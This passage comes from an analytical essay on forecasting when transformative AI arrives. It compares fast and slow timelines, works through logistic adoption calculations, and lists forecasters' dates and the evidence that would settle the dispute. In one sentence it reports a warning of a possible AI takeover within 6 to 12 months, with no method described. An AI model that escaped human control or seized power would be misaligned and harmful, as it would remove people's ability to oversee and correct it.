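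Part of this argument is convincing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, finds that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data still reach very different conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, which suggests that it depends little on technical news.

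But Fisher and Severini place too much of the burden of proof on one side. Patel's forecast rests on how quickly AI is improving at AI research, and it could be right even if every other technology stagnated. Using electricity as a precedent also assumes a view of history, so skeptics who rely on it need to explain why it is the right comparison. Technical facts also change minds, as when Patel gave up a forecast of most of a decade after watching about three months of progress in mathematics.

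Some of the skeptics' technical claims also now look wrong. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini quote, argued that models that learn from people will not perform better than people, but in mathematics, at least, they now do. Measurement can also partly answer the question of innovation and bottlenecks, because it is close to asking whether β in the calculation above is below or above 1.

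### One forecast, many dates

Even people who agree that AI will follow past technologies can get very different dates. Suppose AI has a formative phase of 22 years, the average for energy technologies, and a turnover time Δt between 12 years, as for replacing steam locomotives, and 80, as for all transport infrastructure. On a logistic curve, going from 2.5% to 50% of final use takes

ln 39 / ln 81 × Δt ≈ 0.83Δt

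or about 10 years at the fast end and 67 at the slow end. A forecaster could start the formative phase in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by a wide margin. Another could say that it was already over in 2023, when ChatGPT had become a mass product.

| Assumption | Half of final use, Δt = 12 | Half of final use, Δt = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Formative phase starts in 2012 and lasts 22 years | 2044 | 2101 |
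| Formative phase is over in 2023 | 2033 | 2090 |

The choice of Δt moves the date by 57 years and the choice of starting point by 11. The average also hides how widely the formative phases varied, from 4 to 85 years. With those values, a start in 2012 gives dates from 2026 to 2164.

For chatbots, the later starting point is easier to defend. ChatGPT had about 100 million users after two months, roughly 2% of the world's internet users, and apparently 200 million, roughly 4%, a year later, so it passed 2.5% in between. For AI that does whole jobs without supervision, the formative phase may have ended later or may not be over.

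The halfway date also depends on what the forecaster counts. More than half of American adults under 65 already used generative AI by August 2025, so a forecaster who counts users would say the halfway point has passed, earlier than any date in the table. But they used it for only 5.7% of their working hours, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. If that trend followed a logistic curve towards all working hours, it would reach half in about 2031. If each survey was wrong by just 0.3 percentage points, so that the true rise was from 4.4% to 5.4%, that date would move to about 2035.

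Hours of use also leave out most of the work that agents do on their own. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring work done. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months implies a turnover time of under eight months, far shorter than any in the historical record. But Anthropic builds the technology and its staff have strong reasons to use it, so this turnover time is closer to a lower limit than to a typical case.

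### Invention, spread and effects

Some of the disagreement comes from people forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when AI gains an ability, when organisations put it to use and when society changes. Past technologies are a better guide to some of these dates than to others.

Past transitions are least useful for predicting when someone will invent a new ability. The intervals between past inventions offer little to extrapolate, as the long wait since fission shows. Direct measurements of AI's progress are better evidence, though forecasters using them have also made large errors.

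Past transitions are most useful for estimating how fast a technology spreads once it works, because there are dozens of cases and researchers know some of the reasons they differ. A forecaster can reasonably expect AI to spread faster where it uses existing equipment and more slowly where it needs new machines, approvals or buildings. However, these limits apply mainly to organisations that follow rules. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that criminals can use a new ability without a slow adoption process.

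The record is a useful guide to AI's effects on output and jobs only while there are tasks that people can do and AI cannot. Steam, electricity and computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably, partly because the tasks they improved least limited total output. People still did the tasks that machines could not, and displaced workers could move to them. If AI could do those tasks as well, workers would be closer to the position of horses when engines replaced them.

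Surveys show how much the choice of event matters. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous year's survey. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap between the two dates to the time needed for deployment, but this is doubtful because respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could also do every job. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the wording, which is a reason not to take either date very seriously.

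### What would tell the two camps apart

By late 2026 the forecasts ranged from months to generations.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027* | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
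| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformed economy | Decades, with no date |

The figures for Kokotajlo and Erdil come from the debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. Both agreed that the gap between them was not huge, and that even a 20% chance calls for serious planning. METR's report had led several others to predict earlier dates. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz put the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at slightly below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

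Economic data do not yet show which camp is right. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. These conditions fit their view, but they also fit Patel's, because he does not expect AI to match experts in every field until some time between 2027 and 2030.

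New AI abilities cannot decide the matter alone, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect those too. But they have made one prediction about ability that could be tested soon, which is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. If AI clearly beat such teams over several hundred questions, they would lose one of their reasons for thinking that people will stay in control. The test would need strict rules about which tools people may use, because Narayanan and Kapoor also count people's use of AI as a human ability.

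Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone with a long timeline should reconsider it if AI completes several-week software projects without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% in August was about halfway to the second threshold, if leading a piece of work counts as automating it. Erdil expects robots to do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. That would matter more for the economy than another mathematical proof, because physical work is one of the main weak links.

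The decisive evidence would be growth in American income per person after AI matches the best experts in most fields. In Jones and Tonetti's projections, this growth stays near 2% a year for decades in the slow case and starts at 4.2% in the fast one. Several years of growth above 4%, not counting recovery from a recession, would show that electricity was the wrong comparison. If growth was still close to 2% after AI had had expert ability for ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy, even if Patel had been right about the technology.
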